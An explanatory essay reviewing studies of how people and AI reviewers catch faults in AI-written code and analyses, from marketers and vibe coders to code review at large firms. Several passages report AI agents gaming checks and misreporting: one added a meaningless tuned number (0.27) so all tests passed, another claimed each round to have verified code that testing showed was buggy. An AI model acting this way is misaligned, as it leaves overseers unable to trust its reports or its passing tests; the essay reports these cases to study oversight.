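Two results suggest that many participants looked at a flaw without recognising it. The alternatives often made little difference, even when they pointed directly at a shortcoming. Some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others did not, regardless of how long they spent on a task or how much professional experience they had.

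Lack of effort probably contributed too. Virk and Liu report that some participants seemed uninterested in the details of the method and would have preferred a visual summary. Self-determination theory could explain this, since the participants were judging an invented company's data for a small fee. Virk and Liu describe them as motivated, but the bonus for the top three was a form of outside pressure, and the theory does not predict that such pressure will produce especially careful work. Marketers deciding how to spend their own budgets might have done better. The study cannot test this explanation because it did not measure participants' psychological needs.

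The study also had no comparison group of data scientists, who might have missed some of the same flaws. Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and a current one would probably account for the holidays. But its remaining mistakes might be harder to notice, and the people reading its analyses would have less reason to expect any.

Most puzzlingly, marketers did not use knowledge they almost certainly had. One explanation is that the analyses described methods, while marketers know about customers and campaigns. A mean squared error of 134 million means little to most people. Its square root, about 11,600, is roughly how far the predictions typically missed actual sales, and a marketer could compare that with sales in an ordinary week. Similarly, "the model is linear" is a technical statement, but it implies that a 60% discount brings in three times as many extra sales as a 20% discount, which a marketer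 can judge.

Participants asked for this kind of help. A chief marketing officer complained about the lack of data or illustrations and wrote that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A chart of predicted and actual sales, showing a large error every December, might well have made people think of holidays, but Virk and Liu did not test charts.

### What people who program by prompting report

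*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, with 54 each of non-developers, novice developers and professionals. All three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code could be clean and well structured but was often flawed. They differed more in what they did when something went wrong.

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
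|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review it carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are medians on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and only the last two statements showed statistically significant differences. Asked separately how often they checked the code before using it, about 45% of professionals answered "always". Everyone who answered "never" was a non-developer.

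Fawzy and colleagues suggest that awareness of the risks has spread more widely than the ability to address them. They call this a hypothesis because the survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether respondents could find faults. The awareness may also be shallow. Someone can agree that AI-generated code is often flawed because everybody says so, without knowing what a flaw would look like. The statement about careful testing is also vague. A professional who agrees with it may have read the code and tested unusual inputs, while a non-developer may have clicked every button once.

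Practice coding without AI seemed to matter more than job title. Each step up the scale of weekly hours spent coding without AI was associated with about 15% higher odds of checking AI-generated code more often. Almost half of the non-developers never coded without AI. Fawzy and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups after adjusting for hours spent coding without AI and for how much and how long people had used AI to code, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Writing code may teach people to check it, or careful people may prefer to write more of it themselves.

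The answers don't fit a simple motivational account well. The groups were about equally likely to find vibe coding fun, and 65% of non-developers used it for hobbies, compared with 35% of professionals. People who build something for their own enjoyment should have plenty of autonomous motivation, yet the non-developers checked less often. But someone can want an app without wanting to check it, and a mistake in a hobby project may not matter much.

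The 2025 review by Fawzy and colleagues had bleaker findings. It covered 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, with 132 accounts of whether and how people checked AI-generated code. People skipped the checks in 36% of these accounts, simply trusted the code in another 18%, left the checking to the AI in 10%, and tested or edited the code themselves in 29%.

These percentages do not show how common each habit is, because the researchers defined vibe coding as involving minimal review and excluded sources in which experienced developers checked the code critically throughout. The review is more useful for its description of people who build a working product, run into a bug and do not know how to diagnose it. Fawzy and colleagues call them a new class of vulnerable developers.

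### Rules that a developer does not know

Non-developers can also know things that the programmers don't. If an accountant at the wholesaler saw €0.57 of tax on three €0.99 items, they would know that the tax should be €0.56, while an excellent programmer might approve the code.

An AI reviewer would not necessarily help the programmer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short functions with one planted bug each. In one run, the comments in the code turned out to state the rule that the code broke, so the reviewer only had to compare the two. When the bugs depended on a field's unstated conventions, the models caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. One function estimated a rate between two known rates by a method that was wrong for its field. In one experiment, the AI reviewed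 this function five times, and each time it criticized something else and declared the code correct.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes in detail how an expert caught such a fault. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised an agent for 12 working days while it built software to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent checked its results against those of an established program. Of the 15 problems Nguyen documented, the agent solved ten by itself, and his knowledge helped it solve two more faster. The remaining three required his judgement as a physicist.

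At one point, two of the program's nine outputs still differed slightly from the reference. The agent added an adjustable number to a formula and searched for the value that fitted best, which was 0.27. The program then passed every test. Nguyen asked what 0.27 stood for in the theory, and it did not stand for anything. The number made the results fit for one set of assumptions about the universe but would have given wrong predictions for others. The correct solution took three lines of code and needed no tuned number.

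Careful supervision alone would not have been enough. The agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions adjusting a design that could not represent the physics. Nguyen told it in general terms that the design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, but it carried on. It changed course only after he named the physical effect that the design left out.

This is a single project, described by the person who supervised it, and Nguyen knows a good deal about scientific computing. Experts without that background may find it harder. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a project whose developer was also the user and the domain expert. This made expert evaluation easy to get, but the developer's training in software engineering was decisive. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), a biologist corrected an AI that had chosen unsuitable statistical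 tests and put genes in the wrong categories. The paper concludes that people without such expertise would probably have accepted several of the errors. So a team may need both kinds of knowledge and can't assume that either the developer or the domain expert has both.

### Faults that show in use

People who cannot read code can still use the program, look at its output, or compare that output with an example they have worked out themselves. The faults they can find are largely those that show up in these checks.

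In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems build four web apps in several stages and found 23 faults. An attentive user could see many of them. In one image gallery, clicking a thumbnail opened a different image. In another case, saved favourites pointed to the wrong images after the user reloaded the page. After a request to allow several speakers in the same slot, a speaker-scheduling app dropped its rule that nobody could speak in two slots. The apps ran normally, so a user had to take the action that triggered a fault to see it.

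Vir and colleagues built a tool that lets users state what they expect by clicking on parts of the app. A user might specify that pressing "Apply" must change the displayed total, and the tool then checks whether the code does this. It caught all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four other apps, while the best AI model caught 26. The evaluation measured how well the tool checked the rules, not whether non-programmers would think of them. The tool also checks where a number comes from but not whether it is calculated correctly, so it would miss an error such as rounding tax on each item.

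People can find some of an app's bugs without special tools by using it repeatedly. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes an app whose makers tested it and had the AI repair it. After four rounds, they considered the app nearly free of bugs and concluded that non-developers could do the same. However, they had first devised a formal testing procedure, which most non-developers would not do, and they could only count the bugs they noticed. Still, the AI reported in every round that it had verified its code, and ordinary testing showed otherwise.

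Some wrong results look reasonable. In an example from *FUSION* (2026), an AI set up a nuclear-physics calculation with every radius 22% too large. The program printed a smooth curve and gave no warning. A physicist who only looked at the curve could easily accept it, but one who ran a case with a known answer would have a good chance of noticing the error.

Security flaws are even harder for non-developers to notice, because a program can work perfectly for its users while letting strangers read its records. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) puts the chance that a non-expert would identify such a flaw in the code at "effectively zero". The paper infers this from how badly non-programmers describe what they want rather than measuring it, but the estimate is probably close to the truth.

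| Fault | How someone who cannot read code might find it |
|---|---|
| A discount message appears but the total stays the same | Look at the total |
| Favourites point to the wrong images after a reload | Reload the page and open one |
| The program rounds tax on each item | Work out a three-item invoice by hand |
| Every radius is 22% too large | Run a case with a known answer |
| A tuned number fits only one set of assumptions | Try others, or ask what the number stands for |
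| Strangers can open customers' records | Probably only by luck |

Automated tests could encode some of this knowledge, but someone has to check that the tests are correct. The Python programmers studied by Kaufman and Murali accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. An accountant might judge a test more accurately if it were written as an example, such as "three items at €0.99 should give €0.56 of tax", than if the same rule were written in code.

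### How domain experts check in practice

Experts do not always use the checks available to them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts in which researchers, mostly at American universities, described a time they had used AI for programming. The researchers were domain experts with a median of six years' programming experience, which gave them an advantage over most marketers.

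Of the accounts, 53% mentioned running the code, but only 23% mentioned inspecting its output, 11% domain knowledge or intuition, and 3% automated tests. The true figure for domain knowledge is probably higher, because the researchers counted only what people wrote down, and scientists who glance at a result and find it plausible may not think of this as using their knowledge.

The best checks were simple. One researcher ran the code on two small data files they had made, for which the right answer was obvious. Another compared the output with a few electrical current balances worked out by hand. Others checked whether a table was symmetric, as it should be. A non-programmer with the right background could do any of these with an agent's help. By contrast, one person said they probably accepted the code for a plot immediately.

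Researchers' confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). A domain expert who feels sure about a result may therefore have checked it no better than one who doesn't.

### What more effort can achieve

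Self-determination theory still predicts that some of these people will try harder than others. For example, an accountant who chose to build an invoicing tool, and who knows the customers, would be expected to test it on more invoices than a manager who has to approve a tool they never wanted. None of the studies of non-developers measured psychological needs and then counted how many checks people made, so this prediction is untested.

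How much the extra effort helps depends on the fault. Suppose that a person tries *n* examples chosen at random, and that a proportion *p* of all examples would show the fault in a way this person would recognise. Then:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an accountant could recognise the fault on one invoice in twenty, trying three invoices gives a 14% chance of finding it, and trying thirty gives a 79% chance. Motivation could therefore make a very large difference, perhaps larger than for a developer who reads the code once.

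If *p*, the chance that the reviewer finds the fault by checking one invoice, is zero, checking thirty invoices is no better than checking three. It is zero for a security flaw that no invoice reveals, and for a visible tax error if the reviewer does not know the rounding rule. Effort increases *n*, the number of invoices checked. Knowledge of the business, a clear display of the results and knowing which unusual cases to try increase *p*.

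An experiment could check this by letting some accountants choose which tool to test and assigning tools to others, with invoice errors and security flaws planted in every tool. If the theory is right about effort, the accountants who chose their tool should try more examples and find more of the invoice errors, but miss the security flaws about as often as the others.

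## Ways to keep reviewers skilled and attentive

Accountants and developers catch a fault only if they look at it and know enough to recognise it. Some remedies maintain that knowledge, some get people to look, and some try to make people willing to look by meeting their needs. Researchers have tested few of these remedies by counting the faults that reviewers catch, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work or from developers' opinions.

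Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) gathered the largest collection of opinions in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Survey respondents marked the strategies they had used or seen, then picked the two that had helped most.

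| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of a change and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge of the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage review | 27% | 16% |
| The team blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| The firm assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
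| Review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

People could only choose strategies they knew, so the last column underrates the rarer ones. Training and knowledge-sharing sessions look much better among people who had come across them. Roughly four in five of those people put them in their top two, compared with about a third for extra people or hours. But a strategy could score well because it makes reviewing more pleasant, even if it doesn't help anyone catch faults.

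### Practising the skill

The most direct way to maintain coding skill is to keep coding, so an engineer might spend half a day a week fixing bugs without an agent. Debugging is probably the best use of that time, since the people who learned Trio without AI had their largest lead in debugging. A team could also reuse old bugs whose causes it already knows, so that engineers can check their diagnoses.

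Nobody knows how much practice is enough. Half a day of practice a week is a tenth of an engineer's time, which will seem like too much to a manager who knows an agent could do the same repairs in minutes.

Asking AI to explain the code takes much less effort. When Newman and colleagues asked respondents how they used AI in reviewing, 79% of those asked said they used it to understand pull requests. In the Trio experiment, AI users who kept asking questions scored about as well as people without AI, but they had chosen to work that way, so the questions may not explain their scores. An incomplete explanation can still make a reviewer confident, as happened when programmers judged AI-written assertions. A reviewer could guard against this by writing down what the code should do before asking, and then investigating any difference between those notes and the AI's explanation.

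Many developers already worry about relying on AI too much. In the survey, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after using AI. Of the four most severe problems with AI review that Newman and colleagues identified, this was the only one for which developers had no helpful strategy.

A more demanding measure is to have authors explain a change themselves before anyone approves it. In the survey, 49% of respondents said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. Being asked to explain can also show authors that they can't explain a change, as it did for one of the developers surveyed in Bangladesh.

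Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they were willing to spend effort on an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. But an agent can write a convincing rationale, so a team that wants to know whether the author understands the code would have to ask follow-up questions in conversation. The team could do this for a random sample of changes, because doing it for all of them would take up much of the time that agents save.

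For juniors, protected learning means setting aside some work for them that an agent could do faster, and having a senior engineer go through the result with them. This can still involve AI. In the experiment with high-school students, those whose AI tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no clear loss on the later exam.

Ordinary review comments may no longer teach juniors much. In the survey, 62% agreed that review felt less like mentoring than it used to, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee, whose comments were passed on to an agent by the code's authors, felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". A mentor would therefore have to talk to the junior directly. The firm pays for the slower work and the senior's time, but the junior may then take the skill to a competitor. Firms left to themselves will therefore probably provide less of this training than the industry needs.

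### Getting people to look closely

Smaller changes are easier to inspect properly. In the survey, 60% of respondents said oversized changes had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, while 13% said they had become less common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite large studies of human review in which a smaller share of the comments on bigger changes were useful. They found that AI reviewers also miss more bugs in bigger changes. But splitting a change can hide how its parts interact. If an agent at the wholesaler changes how invoices are rounded in one pull request and the monthly tax report in another, neither pull request shows that the totals will no longer match.

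Another way to save attention is to reserve human sign-off for risky changes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers have time to inspect 300 properly. If they pick at random, they will inspect about 30 of the faulty ones. If a risk score puts 80 of the faulty changes among the 300, they will inspect all 80, but the other 20 will merge without human review. The benefit depends on how well the score identifies faulty changes. The wholesaler's rounding change is a few lines long and passes its test, so a score based on size and test results could easily rate it as safe.

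Meta already does this with a system called RADAR, which scores proposed changes and lets low-risk ones merge without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that median review time was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed, although low-risk changes would presumably have been quicker anyway. Skipping human review also removes a chance for reviewers to learn about the codebase by reading changes to it. The paper describes this trade-off as favourable for now, because the automated changes differ from those that people typically review, but says it may shift as automation spreads.

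Sending people the risky changes also makes faults more common in what they read, raising the share of faulty changes from 10% to 27% in the example. This could help because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

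Airports deal with this problem by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. Wolfe's group also found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer targets when targets became rare again.

Planted faults could do the same for code reviewers. A reviewer who reads 100 real changes a month, two of them faulty, might be given four extra changes with planted faults. The share of faulty changes would rise from 2% to almost 6%. The reviewer would also learn the right answer about 48 times a year, whereas an ordinary missed fault may never be discovered. Because this feedback shows what the reviewer failed to recognise, planted faults could improve skill as well as attention.

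Nobody has shown that the benefit seen in airport screening carries over to code review. A screener spends seconds on an image, while a reviewer has to reason about code for minutes or hours. Writing realistic faults also takes skilled work. If an agent writes them and they all look alike, reviewers will learn to spot the patterns in the agent's faults. And the team needs a reliable way to remove every planted fault before release.

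Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of agents' changes over time, and recommended auditing long runs of approvals and rotating reviewers. In an audit, a second person rereads a sample of what the first approved. This can uncover missed faults, but it is a poor way to compare individuals. In the earlier example, one reviewer caught five faults in ten and another caught two, but the share of their approvals that were sound differed by only about three percentage points. An auditor would have to reread well over 1,000 approvals from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. About 40 planted faults per reviewer would be enough, because each one tests whether the reviewer can catch a fault.

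Audits may be more useful for finding code that nobody has looked at. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development. For accounts that submitted unusually many changes, the share of those changes that another person had reviewed fell below 30%. An auditor with limited time could start with the unreviewed changes from these accounts.

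Rotating reviewers gives them new code to read and spreads knowledge of the codebase, but it takes them away from code they know. Developers seem to prefer staying with familiar code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 30% had narrowed the part of the codebase they reviewed, and this ranked almost as high as the most helpful ways of managing attention. A compromise would be to keep the usual reviewer and occasionally add a second from another team, though this would take up some of that person's time.

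### Tools that change what the reviewer sees

Chou and colleagues built Vibe-GUIDE to help developers keep track of a program while an agent changes it. Next to the usual chat window, it maps the program as up to about eight functional parts, such as budget tracking, with arrows showing how they work together. Parts blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after a change. The developer can click on a part to ask for another change.

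In a test, 16 developers each made three successive changes to a project, eight using the map and eight using chat alone. Both groups completed every task and got similar scores on the main comprehension measure. The developers with the map showed a better understanding of how parts related, found the work more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less. Lower trust could be useful if it makes people check more, but the study did not measure how many faults they caught. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a substantial difference in comprehension.

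Other tools try to interrupt the developer at the right moments. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who used coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs slipping through review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their own codebase. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. The researchers built Hedwig, an agent that uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to stop and ask.

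They tested Hedwig on simulated developers. With a cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four actions that an AI judge had marked as needing a question, plus two that did not need one. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in the form of written rules, asked about two of the four. With a permissive developer who needed no questions, Hedwig still asked four and Claude Code asked none.

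The test did not cover developers who approve requests out of habit. Hedwig would treat those approvals as evidence of trust and request approval less often, which would make the habit worse. It has some protection against this, since developers can set fixed limits that it always enforces, and it requests approval more often after refusals. A safer design might relax its checks only after later testing or an audit confirms that the approvals were sound.

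Even a useful tool can add to reviewers' work. In late 2024, Meta ran a randomised trial of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers who saw the suggestions spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code too. When Meta showed the suggestions to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers, the delay disappeared.

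### Willing reviewers, and where the measures conflict

Self-determination theory also suggests giving reviewers a say in what they review, counting review as real work, and having them discuss code with colleagues. Offering a choice takes little effort, but someone still has to review the code that nobody picks. Narrowing one's reviews to a smaller area is popular, which fits the theory, but people may simply find familiar code easier.

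Recognizing review as work addresses both motivation and overload. In the survey, 41% said they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said they had to merge three pull requests a week. Managers could include review in performance assessments and set aside time for it. If they only count reviews or comments, however, reviewers will produce more of them, which AI makes very easy.

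Discussion could help with relatedness and also pass on unwritten knowledge. If two people at the wholesaler reviewed a billing change together, they might well discuss the rounding rule. Respondents rated knowledge-sharing sessions far above meetings about review culture, so the time is probably better spent on code than on etiquette. However, each discussion takes two people's time, and the evidence that relatedness makes reviewers more careful is weak.

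Some measures that increase scrutiny could undermine reviewers' autonomy. Audits and planted faults involve surveillance and evaluation, which in laboratory experiments reduced people's interest in what they were doing. Losing interest may matter less for reviewers who never enjoyed the work, and the engineers at the Danish company who read AI output line by line did so because they were accountable for it. According to the theory, companies could limit the harm by explaining why the checks exist, letting reviewers help design them, and keeping individual results private, with managers seeing only team totals.

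If results are private, a manager can't act when a reviewer approves everything unread. A firm could test which approach works better by giving some teams private feedback, reporting individual scores to managers in others, and comparing how many planted faults each group catches a year later. If reporting raises the catch rate at first but the gain fades, the theory's prediction about pressure was correct.

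Measures that keep reviewers skilled also conflict with measures that keep them attentive. Having people review only risky changes spares their attention, but it takes away the easy reviews that juniors learn from. A firm could give juniors some low-risk changes to review as training, even though those changes don't need a human check.

### Whether AI review makes human skill unnecessary

Efforts to keep reviewers skilled and attentive would be misplaced if AI could do the reviewing, and Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that it can. According to the paper, human reviewers were never very good at finding deep logical errors, and many of their comments are about style. They tend to approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, which gives a false sense of safety, and they can't keep up with the volume. An independent agent can check every change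 at any hour for far less money, and can explain the code to anyone who wants to learn about it. Monperrus would keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements nobody has given the agent.

Monperrus presents no new data, but the case has become stronger since. Yang, He and colleagues built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from 1,000 real changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, at a cost of about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, which is only five months older, identified 47.7%.

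Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people discovered the other half afterwards. The model found 79.6% of the bugs caught before merging and 64.2% of those discovered later. The second result is impressive because those bugs had already got past whatever human review there was.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and AI together would catch 82.1%. The 50% is not a measured human catch rate. It follows from drawing half of the bugs from those that reviewers had caught, and the combined figure adds the model's share of the rest:

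50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

This assumes that people using AI would still catch everything they had caught without it, which may not be true if they relied on it. The same paper cites a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. A 2024 study summarised in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) is more encouraging. AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for more studies that compare people, AI and the two together.

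AI reviewers also do well on security. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents another benchmark, made up of 265 flaws from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL that were reported only after the code had been merged. Eight leading models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Given such results, it would be a mistake for a firm to rely on people alone to find ordinary bugs or security flaws.

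### Faults that depend on what people wanted

AI reviewers do worse when the code alone doesn't reveal the fault. Yang, He and colleagues found that detection rates fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one company's private code. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The rest more often required knowledge of the project, such as the wholesaler's rounding rule. Writing such rules down would help AI reviewers, but somebody has to know a rule to record it and to notice when it no longer applies.

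The widest gap between human and AI reviewers appeared in a study of written instructions for agents. Many projects contain files that tell agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow, and a mistake in one can affect everything the agents do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to these files. They raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers raised. People often asked whether an instruction was true, complete, current or necessary, while the AI reviewers commented much more on structure.

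This comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage. The AI got credit only for raising the same concern as a person, so its other valid points did not count. The researchers had also switched off web access, and without it a reviewer would struggle to tell whether a software version named in an instruction exists. The AI was also reviewing instructions written in prose rather than ordinary code. Still, the scores were so low that these restrictions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

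People and AI may notice different things. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched whole repositories for bugs. Most of what they reported was real, but none found more than 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. A real bug may not be worth fixing, so someone has to decide which ones matter. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source projects adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of what AI reviewers suggested. The data end in November 2025, and developers may have ignored some good suggestions because they came from a bot.

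### Shared blind spots and false alarms

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that an AI author makes, and suggests using several models. But in 94% of the 928 conversations in Zhong and colleagues' data where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it.

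Using different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were unrelated. In the security benchmark, the best four models each found about three in four flaws. If their misses had been unrelated, all four would have missed the same flaw only about once in the 265 cases (0.25⁴ × 265 ≈ 1). But all eight models missed 23 of the flaws. Some of these may be hard for people to find too. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests, in which larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

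The author's account of the work can also mislead an AI reviewer. Yang, He and colleagues saw agents rely on inaccurate descriptions and code comments. If a coding agent leaves a problem out of its description, an AI reviewer may miss it, as a hurried person would. People who know what the change was supposed to achieve can at least check the result against that goal.

False alarms also create work for reviewers. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test of 12 current models on correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the AI flags 48 of those 50. It would also flag 19 sound changes at the 2% false-alarm rate and about 560 at the 59% rate. At the higher rate, a reviewer would have to find the 48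 real faults among more than 600 warnings.

Even when a model comments on a file that contains a flaw, it may describe a different problem. This happened in 68% of the misses in the security benchmark. A skilled reviewer who followed up the comment might find the real flaw nearby. Someone who could not read the code would have to accept the explanation or ignore it, and an agent told to fix the problem described could leave the real flaw in place.

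So far, AI review has not made workloads easier to manage for the people who use it. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 78% of respondents said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest people were the most likely to use it.

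AI reviewers will probably take over much of the search for ordinary bugs. People will then review fewer changes, mainly those where the AI is unsure, the warnings conflict or the right decision depends on something nobody wrote down. These changes will take more skill to review than the average change does today, but reviewers will have had less practice on ordinary ones.
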